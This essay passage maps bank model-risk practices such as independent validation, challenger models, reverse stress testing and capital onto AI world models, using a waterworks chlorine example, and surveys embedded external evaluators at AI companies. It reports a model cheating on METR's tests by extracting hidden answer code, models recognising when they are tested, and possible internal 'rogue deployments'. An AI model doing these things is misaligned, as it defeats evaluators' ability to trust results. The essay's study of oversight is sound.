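Several recent works apply bank model risk management to AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from the 2011 US guidance and extends it to AI agents. It describes effective challenge as an adversarial process that loses its value if competence, incentive or influence is missing. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) takes the British supervisors' principles, including independent validation, to safety-critical uses of complex models. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

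*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the bank approach assumes a validated model stays stable until its next review, which may not be true of an AI system that keeps learning or whose supplier keeps updating it. More generally, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced AI still make comparatively little use of established risk management.

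These works concern AI agents and complex models in general. The closest parallel for world models comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who want developers to state their assumptions so that regulators and the public can challenge them, as in other safety-critical industries. How particular bank practices would apply to world models is mostly inferred from the banking record.

### Three bank practices at the waterworks

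An independent validator of the chlorine model would need to know more about water treatment than about logic, because a computer can check the proof, but only someone who understands water treatment is likely to ask about by-products. The validator would also have to confirm that the proof describes the system in use, which Ammann lists among the open problems. In banking, the model in use has differed from the one approved. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model contained a component that its validators had never approved.

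A separately built world model would serve as a challenger. Suppose a second team studies the river and the town's health records without seeing the first team's model, and includes by-products in its own. If a plan were safe in one model and harmful in the other, the disagreement would expose the gap before anyone used the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar test for world models that AI systems have learned from data, in which testers would check whether the learned model gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. They also suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree.

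Reverse stress testing needs more adaptation. A bank searches for failures inside its loss model, but a formal proof already covers every scenario in the world model, so searching there would find nothing. Testers have to relax the assumptions behind the proof and search for a case in which the safety claim is false, which is a form of falsification.

For example, the chlorine proof assumes that the pump delivers the full dose. If the system keeps ordering the minimum dose of 0.25, the level settles at 0.25 times the share delivered, divided by the share of chlorine lost each hour. If the pump delivers the full dose and 40% of the chlorine is lost each hour, the level settles at 0.625. If the pump delivers only 80% and 20% is lost, it settles at 1. Both levels are safe, so someone testing each fault separately would miss that 80% delivery and 40% loss together bring the level to exactly 0.5,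 where any further loss makes the water unsafe.

To rank such scenarios by plausibility, the waterworks would need records of how often pumps underdeliver and whether they do so more often in warm weather. No record would help with an effect that nobody had thought of.

| Practice | Data | Access | Authority | Where the parallel comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Results of the system's past actions, including near misses | World model, specification, proof and the system in use | Refuse approval or require changes | *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* for complex models; inferred for world models |
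| Separately built world model | Measurements that the developer did not select | The AI system's plans, but not the developer's model until the second one is finished | Make the developer explain disagreements before acting on a plan | Inferred; Dalrymple and colleagues propose related tests |
| Search for the most plausible harm | Failure rates of parts and assumptions; past accidents | A way to rerun approved plans under different assumptions | Suspend a plan during an investigation | Inferred; ARIA invited proposals for adversarial evaluation of verified systems |

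### Waiting for a rare failure

A trading desk gets a new outcome for its VaR model every trading day. If the days are independent, n days without an exception give about 95% confidence that the true exception rate is below 3/n, so 300 such days give about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Suppose the town wants 99.9% confidence that its water will be safe for a year. By the formula above, the model's chance of error in any hour must be no more than about one in 8.8 million. To show this from experience alone, with the same 95% confidence, the waterworks would have to run for 3,000 years without an error. Running 3,000 identical plants for a year would be enough only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely if they all use the same model.

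A world model also makes ordinary predictions, which makes the problem somewhat less serious. The chlorine model makes 8,760 a year, and engineers can check them even if nobody ever falls ill. These checks would quickly expose a wrong survival rate. But banks' VaR models also did well on ordinary days before 2007, and a catastrophe may come from conditions that the ordinary predictions never covered.

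### A faster search than any trader's

A trader who picks the best of 1,000 trades tends to pick one whose risk the model understates. A capable AI system might compare a billion plans. If model errors were normally distributed, the average error on the best-rated option would rise only from about 3.2 to 6.1 standard deviations.

Omitted effects could be much worse. Suppose one plan in a million causes serious harm that the world model leaves out. A trader considering 1,000 plans would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an AI system considering a billion would find about 1,000. If some of those plans look better than the alternatives because the model leaves out the harm, the system will tend to choose one of them. The verifier would approve it, since it uses the same model.

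Dalrymple and colleagues recognize a version of this problem for specifications. A measure of harm that works well in normal situations can fail when a system optimizes against it, so they say a specification may need to be highly accurate. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. This helps, but the system will still look for the best plan that satisfies the specification, much as JPMorgan's traders kept within their VaR limit while tripling the size of their portfolio.

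### What replaces capital?

A bank's capital absorbs losses from any cause, including one that no model contained. A safety margin in a world model covers only errors about the quantity it applies to. For example, if people become ill only when the chlorine level falls below 0.2, a minimum of 0.5 leaves room for errors about chlorine but doesn't protect people from its by-products.

The closest substitutes for capital are limits on how much damage a system can do for any reason, such as confining it to one waterworks or keeping a manual shutoff. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. If the chance of error is one in 10,000 each hour, the guaranteed probability of no error is 99.8% for a one-day approval, compared with 42% for a one-year approval. But renewing the one-day approval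 every day for a year still gives 42% for the whole year, unless people use the reviews to correct the model.

Governments can repay a failed bank's depositors, but money can't undo every harm that an advanced AI system might cause. That is a reason to demand more accuracy from a world model than from a bank's model, even though there is less evidence to check it against.

### Do two world models share their mistakes?

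Dalrymple and colleagues describe how redundancy can make a system safer. If two components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both components, they fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Different world models could easily fail for the same reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one option, having language models write them, and similar language models learn from much of the same text. If that text rarely mentions by-products, two teams using different AI systems might both leave them out. Agreement between their models would then be weak evidence that either is right, as it would be for two mortgage models fitted to the same years of rising house prices. A second team could reduce the problem by using its own measurements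 and having subject experts write part of the model, but this would be slower and more expensive.

### Who could challenge an AI developer?

Outside testers of advanced AI now mostly examine the systems themselves, not formal world models. But the same people would probably have to challenge a developer's world model, and their experience shows what they could demand.

Outside evaluators have often had little time to test AI models. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5. Apollo Research, another evaluator, now has much longer, four months, for a project at OpenAI.

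Access has also come with restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards, but the results were still hard to interpret because the model cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A bank's VaR model can't cheat on its backtest, although the people who use it might.

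METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said it had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier external evaluations. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" but could not have made them very robust. In a report like this, an evaluator can criticize a company's monitoring as well as its models.

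Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and models can also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

### Bank supervisors as a precedent

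Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked more broadly whether the industry should be allowed to police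 itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it proposed to slow.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's first steps in October. Evaluators need expertise, and they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

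Independent evaluation also needs money. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work such as risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture knows how companies use AI, but it also makes money by helping clients adopt it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

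OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is unfavorable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

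Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators but thought it fell short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The rule about employees matters because investigators at both Bear Stearns and Credit Suisse learned much from what staff had said to each other. An evaluator who can't freely report such conversations may know about a problem but be unable to make it public.

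### Power to delay a release

Evaluators who find a serious fault can publish it and hope that the developer or the public responds. Bank supervisors can also restrict a model's use, as the ECB did after its inspections. But supervisors don't always use their access and legal power. The OCC received emails about JPMorgan's VaR change and asked no questions at the time.

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the lack of such powers. It praised the government's AI Security Institute but noted that the institute is not a regulator. Because the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, it can't be sure of seeing a model before release or of getting a company to act when they disagree about safety. The committee listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps.

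Some developers now favor legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. A law would make it harder for a company to withdraw evaluators' access after an unwelcome finding. But evaluators would have the influence that effective challenge requires only if someone also had the power to stop a release based on their findings.

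Secrecy may be easier to deal with. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. One approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. World models might also need less secrecy. A developer could publish its assumptions about chlorine and let any chemist look for what is missing, without releasing the AI system that chooses the doses.
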